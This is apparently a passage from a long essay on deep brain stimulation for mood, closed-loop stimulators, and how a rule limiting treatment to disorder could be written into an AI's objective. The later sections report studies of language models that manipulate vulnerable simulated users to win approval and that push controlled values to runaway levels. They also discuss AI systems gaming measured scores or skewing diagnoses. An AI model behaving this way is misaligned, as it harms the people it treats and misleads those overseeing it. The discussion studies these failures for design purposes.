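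It is harder to decide whether the request was really hers, because she made it with the current on. Schermer thinks a change in outlook belongs to a person if they understand how it came about and approve of it afterwards. But approval given only after treatment proves little, as in Améry's case. Other writers Schermer cites require approval beforehand. With a stimulator, a doctor can at least ask the patient whether she approves, once with the device on and once with it off. Schermer would find approval in both states reassuring but not essential, though designers of an AI should probably require it.

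A patient whose device is off may still be well enough to decide. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) cites research in which only 5.4 per cent of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6 per cent had impaired reasoning. It also warns that doctors who test whether a choice is authentic will tend to reject choices they dislike.

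Schermer concludes that turning off the device was probably justified, because even a competent patient's wish doesn't oblige a doctor to act, and the limits of medicine leave room for professional judgement. An AI could not rely on this reasoning in the same way, because the restoration rule is supposed to limit the AI's discretion.

### How much one patient can show

*It's Like It's Not Her Anymore* (2016) describes a third case, Ms. L., a shy 31-year-old with severe Tourette syndrome. Stimulation reduced her tics for 15 weeks. They then returned almost to their old level, and changing the settings didn't help. When her doctors reduced the current, the tics came back in full. She said she had felt a new way and didn't want to go back.

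Although Ms. L.'s treatment had officially failed, Ford (2016) argues in *Unexpected Benefits that Challenge the Orthodoxy of DBS Outcomes* that an unintended benefit can still be a proper benefit. He also rejects the idea that each person has one natural self that treatment should preserve. If Ms. L. can go on shaping the self she wants, he sees the stimulator as no worse than the other tools people use to change themselves. The restoration rule might allow her to keep the stimulator anyway, because it was still suppressing some of her tics, a partial improvement that Denys's patient did not have.

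The man in Tübingen is enough to show that a treatment for anxiety can raise mood well past normal, and Denys's patient is enough to show that mood can improve while the disorder remains. But neither case shows whether the doctor was right to refuse, because nobody followed these patients with the current turned up or left on. The Tübingen man's ratings also came from one session, and he may have expected a higher voltage to feel better. The cases also don't show how often stimulation has such effects, since doctors are more likely to describe unusual patients.

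### Benefit, harm and the patient's wish

In *DBS makes you feel good!*, Pacholczyk (2011) illustrates the choice of setting with an imaginary patient, Philip, who has brain electrodes for severe depression. At setting 1 he still has mild symptoms but no longer meets the criteria for depression. At setting 2 he has average well-being. At setting 3 he is very cheerful and energetic and tries to make up for lost time. At setting 4 he is often ecstatic and misjudges some situations, which he only partly realises. At setting 5 he is manic and legally unable to make decisions about his treatment.

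If treatment only has to remove disease, settings 1 and 2 are equally good. Pacholczyk thinks few doctors would be satisfied with setting 1 if they could safely offer more. Under the restoration rule, doctors would stop at setting 2, although Philip seems to live at least as well at setting 3.

Pacholczyk argues that a doctor who refuses setting 3 has to justify the refusal. Doctors already do work that treats no disease, such as taking blood and organs from donors. Philip has already taken the risk of surgery, so trying another setting adds less risk than operating on a healthy person would. Few specialists do this work, so he can't easily go elsewhere. Pacholczyk mentions a real patient who chose her setting by how she wanted to feel, but one report doesn't show that the practice is safe.

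She draws on criteria that Synofzik proposed in 2009 for enhancement drugs, under which doctors should weigh the expected benefits and risks and respect the person's own choice. In an earlier paper, he and Schlaepfer had argued that lower symptom scores aren't enough unless they help patients pursue their own goals. Under Synofzik's criteria, as in welfarist psychiatry, whether the patient has a disease doesn't decide the matter.

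These criteria work well for Philip. They allow setting 3 if he wants it, while setting 4 threatens his judgement and setting 5 destroys it. They are less decisive for the man in Tübingen, because nobody knew whether a slightly higher voltage would benefit or harm him. A doctor could have found out by raising it a little for a week and then seeing him again, and the criteria seem to favour that over refusing.

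An AI with the goal of making people happier could satisfy the criteria too easily. It would count happiness itself as the benefit, and it might be able to cause the person's wish for it, so its designers would again need a record of what the person wanted beforehand. Synofzik also allows a doctor to provide something whose medical risks outweigh its benefits if it serves the person's wider interests. That exception is reasonable for a doctor who knows the patient, but an AI could use it to justify almost any setting a patient requested.

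### Stimulators that adjust themselves

In each of these cases a person chose the voltage. A closed-loop stimulator adjusts the current by itself in response to a brain signal. Regulators have recently approved such devices for Parkinson's disease, according to *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025). *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) compares them to a home thermostat. The simplest version switches on when

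signal − reference ≥ threshold

and switches off when the difference falls below the threshold. More elaborate versions increase the current as the difference grows.

Closed-loop stimulation resembles the restoration rule in hardware, because the device acts only when something seems wrong. The most developed version for depression comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Krystal, Chang and colleagues describe the procedure in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. They first place ten temporary electrodes in a patient's brain. Over ten days in hospital, they look for a site where stimulation lifts mood at once and for a signal that rises with the severity of the depression and falls with stimulation. They then implant a permanent device that stimulates only when the signal is high. In a patient reported in 2021, the signal was a fast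 rhythm in the amygdala. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a 2026 review, reports that her depression went into rapid and sustained remission.

Results since then are encouraging but come from very few people. The researchers had enrolled four patients by the time of *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2024). They could repeatedly produce immediate improvement, and intermittent stimulation could sustain it. A 2025 review, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found only five studies of such devices in psychiatry, with one to five patients each. SocialMag's *Après 31 ans de dépression sans répit, un homme de 44 ans* reports on a preprint about a man who had been depressed for 31 years. His mood scores improved by 59 per cent after four months of self-adjusting stimulation, and the improvement lasted at least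 30 months.

In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that five of six patients had reached remission with its closed-loop device, DeepAxtiv. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), the trial had no control group, the team had not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that plans to seek approval for the device.

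Early results for ordinary stimulation also looked good. Beeker and colleagues list a 2008 study in which 12 of 20 patients improved within six months of starting stimulation around area 25. Krystal and colleagues report that in a later trial of much the same region, with 90 patients, 20 per cent responded to real stimulation and 17 per cent to sham stimulation. The researchers stopped that trial halfway because it was unlikely to succeed. In another trial, with 29 patients and a different target, the response rates were 20 and 14 per cent. The San Francisco trial includes a better test in its final stage, which *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes. Patients receive closed-loop and fixed-schedule stimulation in random order, without knowing which is which.

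### Who chooses the set point

Researchers choose which brain signal these devices respond to by comparing brain recordings with the patient's symptoms. They then choose a set point, the level the signal must reach before the current switches on. Because researchers choose that level, the devices don't show what a normal mood is, even if they work. An AI's objective would also need a set point.

Suppose a device takes ten readings in a day, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 58, 62, 65 and 70. With a cut-off of 60, it stimulates after three of the readings, with a cut-off of 50 after six, and with a cut-off of 30 after all ten. The patient's brain is the same in each case, though in a real patient stimulation would also change the later readings. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how much low mood the patient should be left with.

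The signal may also fail to distinguish disorder from ordinary feeling. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* (2025) reports a trial with 26 patients, half of whom responded once everyone knew they were receiving stimulation. Patients with less theta, a slow rhythm, in one deep brain region did better. But *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that the same rhythm also tracked passing anxiety. A device that responded to it might react to a patient's nerves before an exam as if her depression had returned. Area 25 poses a similar problem because it becomes active in anyone who thinks of something sad. If a patient's husband died, a stimulator that responded to that activity might suppress her grief.

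A depression signal may not provide an upper limit either. Like the Hamilton scale, it might not distinguish contentment from ecstasy, so it might not show that the current was too strong. Some experimental devices for Parkinson's disease use two thresholds, and a device for mood might need a second signal to detect excessive elation. Detecting it would matter most in bipolar disorder, where too much stimulation might bring on mania. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* describes a trial of the San Francisco method in patients with the disorder.

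In *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 70 per cent of the 23 researchers interviewed thought that enhancement with these devices would eventually be feasible, though all of them thought it should wait. If a signal tracked happiness as well as depression, a patient's existing implant might be enough for enhancement, and someone would only have to change the set point.

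## Giving the rule to an AI: objectives, diagnosis by language models, and the law

A self-adjusting stimulator switches on when a brain signal crosses a level researchers have chosen. An AI following the restoration rule would need a similar level for the whole person and a way to tell who falls below it. Its designers could write the level into the AI's objective and leave the diagnosis to a language model. They would also have to obey laws that already separate treating illness from improving the healthy, although those laws have a different purpose.

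### The rule as a penalty

Let *s* be the AI's measurement of how well a person's mood or desire is functioning, and let θ (theta) be the threshold below which the person counts as disordered. The simplest version of the rule penalises the AI for any shortfall:

penalty = max(0, θ − *s*)

If θ is 70, the AI gets a penalty of 10 points for a person at 60 and no penalty for a person at 70, 90 or 140. The AI tries to make the total penalty as small as possible.

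This removes the main incentive for wireheading. An AI that maximises happiness is rewarded for every increase, so it always has a reason to go further. Under the penalty, an AI gets no reward for raising someone from 90 to 140.

The AI Safety Book describes a similar device, which it calls an artificial conscience. A separate model estimates how much wellbeing each of the AI's possible actions would produce, and any action with an estimate below a threshold loses a fixed number of points. This is a sensible way to stop an AI from doing serious harm while it pursues some other goal, but a fixed penalty would work badly for treatment. If the AI lost the same number of points for every disordered person, it would gain by nudging someone from 69 to 70 and gain nothing by lifting someone from 10 to 60. Under the shortfall penalty, these improvements are worth 1 and 50 points.

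To use the formula, the designers still have to decide what *s* measures. They have to fix θ in advance, because a cut-off that the AI recalculates from the people it has treated can move. They also have to specify how the formula handles a death, since a dead person has no score and the AI might otherwise count the death as the end of a shortfall.

The biggest gap is that the formula contains only half of the rule. It gives the AI no reason to make anyone euphoric, but no reason to avoid doing so either.

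### Why the AI would overshoot

Indifference to euphoria might seem harmless, but it stops being harmless once treatment is uncertain. As an illustration, suppose θ is 70 and patients' results follow a bell curve around whatever level the AI aims at, with a standard deviation of 5. If *z* is the distance between the aim and the threshold in standard deviations, then:

average shortfall = 5 × [φ(*z*) − *z* × (1 − Φ(*z*))]

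Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the share of the curve below *z*.

| Level the AI aims at | Average shortfall | Share of results below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 75 | 0.42 | 16% |
| 80 | 0.04 | 2.3% |
| 85 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

Aiming exactly at the threshold leaves half the patients below it. Aiming higher always reduces the penalty a little more, so the AI does best by aiming as high as it can. The same applies to healthy people. Someone whose score varies around 80 without treatment has an average shortfall of 0.04, which the AI can remove by raising them to 100. This is the preventive argument for enhancement, which the restoration rule was worded to exclude.

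The penalty can even favour an electrode over a drug. Suppose a drug leaves a patient at 75 on average, with ordinary ups and downs, while an electrode keeps them in constant bliss at 140. The AI's penalty is 0.42 for the drug and zero for the electrode. It would choose the electrode because the patient's mood never varies, even though the formula gives no credit for bliss. A good measure of function would prevent this by giving an unchanging mood a low score, but a questionnaire about how the patient feels would not.

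Penalizing the AI for treatment would make it stop raising its aim at some point. Suppose each extra point of aim adds *c* penalty points. Aiming slightly higher helps only when the result would otherwise fall below 70, so the AI stops when the chance of such a result equals *c*. With *c* at 0.1 it aims at about 76, with *c* at 0.01 at about 82, and with *c* at 0.001 at about 85. The stopping point therefore rises as the treatment penalty shrinks, and the size of that penalty has nothing to do with health.

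The designers could instead add an upper limit, U, and penalise the AI on both sides:

penalty = max(0, θ − *s*) + max(0, *s* − U)

With U at 90, the best aim is 80, and fewer than 5 per cent of results fall outside the range. With U at 80, the best aim is 75, and nearly a third of results fall outside it. A narrower range protects better against euphoria, but it gives the AI many more occasions to intervene.

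No disease concept determines where U should be. Mania and unresponsive bliss may count as disorders, but a person can be very cheerful without either. The designers could set U using the patient's history or wishes, or plain caution. Any of these may be a good choice, but the designers would be adding it to the disease concept.

### Optimising less hard

Much of this trouble comes from telling the AI to make the penalty as small as possible. Some AI safety researchers have instead tried to design systems that do a task well enough and then stop, an approach they call mild optimisation.

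The obvious version is to accept any plan whose average shortfall is below, say, 0.5. Aiming at 75 passes this test, but so does permanent bliss, and the test doesn't rank one above the other.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a more promising design called a quantilizer. It starts with a pool of plans that the designers consider fairly safe, such as the treatments human psychiatrists would choose. It ranks them by how well it expects them to work, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best one. This makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original pool. If one in 100,000 of the psychiatrists' plans would leave a patient permanently euphoric, an AI picking from the top 1 per cent would choose such a plan at most one time in 1,000.

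That is reassuring for one patient but less so for a million, since it allows up to 1,000 disasters. The guarantee also weakens if the AI makes a long series of choices for each patient. Still, a quantilizer has an advantage over the penalty, because it takes its limit from what psychiatrists actually do and so doesn't depend on which account of disease is right. But it also copies their mistakes. A quantilizer built on American practice in 1968 could have chosen to try to make gay men heterosexual.

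In 2024 Simon Dima, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues described systems that try to bring the expected result into a target range rather than maximise or minimise it. This fits the restoration rule better than maximising does, but someone still has to specify the range.

### Tests of set-point goals

The two-sided penalty resembles homeostasis, in which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within limits. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have more goals of this kind. Overheating a body defeats the purpose of warming it, in addition to having bad side effects. Pihlakas thinks bounded goals also give an AI less reason to take extreme measures, because it gains nothing beyond a certain point.

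*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to keep a number close to a target while random changes pushed it up or down. After every step, the models saw the current state and the history of their actions. Both mostly succeeded when they had only one number to control. If it was too high, they waited for it to come down.

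When two independent numbers each had a target of 100, both models sometimes pushed one number far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed well for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second number although it was already above the target. By step 100 it was 227 points too high. In another run, the model added a larger amount each time, leaving the number almost 11,000 points above the target. The first number stayed within a few points of its target throughout.

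These results bear directly on the restoration rule, which would have an AI regulate both mood and desire and would often require it to do nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have difficulty waiting, since with two targets they couldn't apply what they had done correctly with one. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, discusses the experiments. In it, a reply to a reader gives the example of an AI that makes you "excessively happy" while you suffer from the excess.

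However, both models were small ones from 2024. The paper presents selected failures without an overall failure rate, so it shows that such runaway behaviour can happen but not how often. Nobody has shown that a current model would treat a patient's mood like one of these numbers.

One of the paper's suggested explanations is still useful to designers. If training adds separate rewards together, a model can do well by pursuing one and neglecting the other. Combining mood and desire into a single score creates the same problem. If the minimum for each is 70, a woman with a mood of 100 and a desire of 40 has an average of 70 and therefore no shortfall, although her desire is 30 points too low. Designers can avoid this by calculating the two shortfalls separately.

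An AI may also lose track of its goal over a long period. *Technical Report* (2025) tested language models in simulations where they had to pursue a different goal for a while, then return to the original one. The longer the interruption, the further their stated goals moved from their instructions. The models' statements generally matched their behaviour, so designers could check a treating AI by regularly asking what it is trying to do. This check would be much less useful if the model had learned to conceal its aims.

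### Pressure on the score and the diagnosis

Even an AI that keeps to its target range can only keep the measured score there. Suppose it tries 20 treatments on a patient, each of which leaves her true score at 62, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking treatment will score about 71. With the threshold θ at 70, the AI records no shortfall and stops, although she is still 8 points below the threshold. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores produces this error even if the AI does nothing to game the measurement, and the error grows with the number of treatments compared.

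An AI can also influence the score directly. It could learn to give the questionnaire after a good day, or to persuade patients that their remaining symptoms aren't worth mentioning.

How an AI distorts the diagnosis depends on its objective. An AI that minimises the shortfall gains by recording ill people as healthy. An AI that tries to make everybody happier, but may act only after a diagnosis, gains by recording healthy people as ill, much as therapists fudge diagnoses for insurers.

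Designers can reduce this pressure by having a separate system make the diagnosis. The AI Safety Book recommends an independent evaluator for its artificial conscience for much the same reason. But the diagnosing system relies on what the patient says, and the treating AI may have been talking to the patient for months. If the treating AI tells a contented man every day that his contentment is numbness, he may eventually report feeling numb.

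Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems learn to exploit people in this way. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, including users in conversations that resembled therapy. The models learned to manipulate users who were open to manipulation, even when only 2 per cent of users were. They behaved properly with everyone else, so the problem would be hard to find by checking a random sample of conversations. The experiment shows that an AI can learn whom to manipulate without anyone telling it to. It doesn't show that commercial chatbots do the same, because the users were simulated and the training rewarded approval directly.

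Carroll and another group of colleagues examined the underlying problem mathematically in the same year. They considered eight ways of judging an AI that can change what people want, such as by a record of what people wanted beforehand or by what they end up wanting. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

### How well language models diagnose

A language model is the obvious candidate for the separate diagnosing system, because it can question every patient in the same way and never gets tired. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* reviews seven studies that tested models on written case descriptions. Most found that the models performed well, and some found that they did as well as professionals. But the models were mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation. Also, choosing the right diagnosis for someone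 who is plainly ill is easier than noticing that a person has no disorder.

More recent studies that count wrong diagnoses as well as missed ones report weaker results. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance*, tested language models on cases from a book that accompanies the DSM. GPT-4o found 77 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but only 40 per cent of the diagnoses it made were correct. When the researchers guided the models through decision trees written by experts, the second figure rose to 65 per cent and the first fell slightly, to 71 per cent.

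A follow-up, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), compared four newer models on 106 of these cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 257 diagnoses, of which 124 were correct. OpenAI's o3-pro, which works through a problem before answering, made 183, of which 135 were correct. Sarma then had the models compare their diagnoses in pairs and drop any that another diagnosis explained better. This removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only 3 correct ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 8 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones for o3-pro.

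Extra diagnoses matter under the restoration rule even when the patient is ill. If an AI correctly diagnoses a man's depression but wrongly adds a disorder of desire, it gains permission to change his desire, which was working properly.

In one of the 106 cases the patient had no disorder, and all four models diagnosed one anyway. This case is the most relevant to an AI that must leave healthy people alone, but it isn't a fair test, because the instructions stated that the patient had one or more diagnoses. To measure how often models invent disorders, researchers would need many more healthy cases and a question that allowed "none" as an answer.

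Healthy cases matter because most of the people an AI talks to would be healthy. Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of depressed people and wrongly diagnoses 10 per cent of everyone else. In a clinic where 600 of 1,000 patients are depressed, 480 of its 520 diagnoses are correct. Among 1,000 ordinary users, of whom 100 are depressed, only 80 of its 170 diagnoses are correct. An AI that did well in a hospital trial could therefore be wrong about most of the people it diagnosed after its release.

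The kinds of mistakes models make also make the rule harder to apply. *MentalBench* (2026), which tests models on 23 DSM disorders, finds that they often confuse major depression with adjustment disorder, a milder diagnosis for people who react badly to a stressful event. This confusion occurs close to the border between illness and ordinary unhappiness. Models also confuse major depression with bipolar disorder, in which a treatment that lifts mood may trigger mania.

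*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests models in counselling conversations and counts it as a failure when they describe normal emotions in clinical terms. It grades these failures by severity. Speculating that an everyday experience is typical of a personality disorder is less serious than using the supposed disorder to explain a range of unrelated difficulties, and recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence is more serious still. The benchmark also penalises the opposite failure, dismissing real distress. The first failure would be more dangerous in an AI that could act on its own suggestions than in a chatbot, whose user can ignore the advice.

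Other evidence suggests that models can be more cautious than people. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews and assessed 100 possible symptoms, while 108 early-career clinicians watched the recordings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were the most accurate models, each matching an expert panel on 72 per cent of the items, which put them ahead of about 64 per cent of the clinicians. Clinicians tended to report symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered that it was unclear whether a symptom was present. This is good evidence that language models don't always over-diagnose, although three interviews are too few to settle the matter, and recognising a symptom isn't the same as deciding that someone has a disorder.

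Results on personality disorders are also mixed. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), the best models scored higher on average than mental health professionals. Borderline personality disorder made up 54 per cent of all diagnoses by models and professionals, and the models were especially prone to over-diagnosing it. But OpenAI's GPT models also leaned towards finding no disorder. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also reports that models err in both directions when judging severe cases.

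So the tendency to over-diagnose probably depends more on the model and the question than on anything common to all language models. Better models and better instructions should reduce it, at least for textbook cases, but real records are harder. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus on hospital records in China, and all three were less reliable for rare diagnoses. Accuracy was also lower for adolescents and young adults, who may be among the people most likely to confide in a chatbot.

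Copies of one model may agree with each other, as the rule requires, but different models may not. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states this worry in its title. If companies used different models, whether an AI was allowed to alter someone's mood might depend on which company they used, much as a patient's diagnosis now depends on which clinician they see.

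Testing an AI on simulated patients before its release might not reveal such errors. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) examined 28,800 questionnaire responses that language models had produced while playing patients. Of the 9,590 with scores high enough to suggest moderate depression, less than 3 per cent broke the DSM rule that depression must include low mood or loss of pleasure. Each simulated patient looked believable, and the distortions appeared only across the whole population. Similarly, each diagnosis made by an AI might seem reasonable to a doctor who reviewed it, even if the total number of diagnoses was far too high.

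*The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding* argues that people should remain in charge of diagnosis because mental disorders shade into normality and chatbots can't reliably say where to draw the line. Clinicians can't reliably do so either, so this isn't a good reason to think they are more accurate. The paper's better argument is about the purpose of diagnosis. It says clinicians should treat a diagnosis as provisional and ask people what matters to them and what they need. A clinician who works this way can correct a doubtful diagnosis in conversation, but an AI that needs a yes or no before it may act loses that flexibility.

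### How the law uses disease

Laws on medical products already give disease a special role. In the United States, a product is a drug or a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most products intended to affect the structure or function of the body also qualify, including a pill or an electrode meant to lift normal mood. The law therefore covers the tools that matter most to wireheading, even when their makers intend them for enhancement. Once regulators approve a drug for some disorder, though, a doctor can usually prescribe it to a healthy person.

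The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, doesn't intend to apply its device requirements to what it calls general wellness products, under a policy that it first issued in final form in 2016 and revised in January 2026. These are low-risk products that their makers promote only for general wellness, which can include relaxation, stress management and sexual function. A product falls outside the policy if its maker claims that it treats an anxiety disorder or restores a function that disease has impaired.

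The restoration rule is nearly the reverse of the wellness policy. It allows an AI to restore impaired function but not to go further, whereas under the wellness policy the FDA mostly leaves alone low-risk products meant to improve healthy people, and asks for evidence when a company promises to restore something. In 2024, for example, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a smartphone app for people who already take antidepressants for major depression. A meditation app that promises only relaxation needs no such clearance, although the same people may use it for the same reason.

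The two approaches differ because they address different dangers. The FDA worries that ill people will rely on a product that doesn't work, so it makes sense for the agency to start with claims about disease. The restoration rule is for an AI whose methods might work too well. A company could obey both by treating only disorders and getting the FDA's permission to do so, but it has a commercial incentive to offer to make healthy people happier and never mention depression, because it can then avoid a good deal of scrutiny.

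One limit in the FDA's policy would help here, because it excludes implants and other products that could injure people unless they are regulated further. The policy's examples of overly risky products have included electrical brain stimulation to improve memory. The exclusion depends on the danger of the method, so it applies even if nobody mentions a disease. But a chatbot that changed people's moods and desires through conversation alone might look harmless by this standard.

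American law on dietary supplements makes a similar distinction. A company may say that a supplement supports a healthy mood, but not that it treats depression. The label must also say that the product isn't meant to treat or prevent any disease.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a statute on AI therapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let an AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. An AI may draft a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The statute also bars professionals from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, which an AI following the restoration rule would have to do first.

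The Illinois statute covers more than treating disease. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat "or improve" a person's mental health, so a service meant to make healthy people happier could fall under it. However, it exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that cheers up a lonely user, and isn't presented as therapy, is therefore in a much better legal position than one that offers to treat depression, though a court might look at what the service actually does.

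European law comes closer to the restoration rule in one respect, because a medical purpose can permit uses of AI that would otherwise be banned. The EU's AI Act forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to its preamble, the ban on harmful manipulation also shouldn't interfere with lawful psychological treatment of a mental disease. Companies therefore have a reason to define disease broadly, whereas the American wellness policy gives them a reason to avoid the word.

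### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have published their own rules on users' wellbeing, and these rely much less on the concept of disease. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what the user wants at the moment. It accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also provide emotional support, but it should care whether the user has other support in their life.

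OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, refers to disorder more directly. In October 2025, OpenAI revised it to instruct models not to encourage delusions or mania, and added a section on respecting users' ties to other people. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so few true cases, a detection system would raise many false alarms, which would matter a great deal if the response were a drug but matter less when it is a careful reply or a helpline number.

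Both documents mostly regulate conversation, so they don't say how far an AI may raise someone's mood with a drug or an electrode. Extending endorsement to those tools would give different answers from the restoration rule. Cliff, the shy marketing worker, could try paroxetine if he would still approve after thinking it over, whether or not he had a disorder. The widow could refuse treatment for a depression she regarded as part of her mourning. An AI would have no reason to exaggerate anyone's diagnosis, because treatment wouldn't depend on having one.

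It would have a reason to influence what people endorse. In its constitution, Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling Claude not to manipulate people, and suggests checking whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. This is a good test for hidden pressure, but it is weaker against an AI that openly and sincerely argues for a happier life and persuades all its users.

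It is also hard to tell whether someone endorses a pleasure. The American woman who spent whole days using her stimulator sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back a short time later, according to the original case report, which Alexey Turchin quotes in an essay on wireheading. Her requests to limit it seem the better guide to what she would have endorsed on reflection, since she made them knowing both the pleasure and the harm it was doing her. An AI holding the device would have had to judge which request to follow while she was demanding it back.
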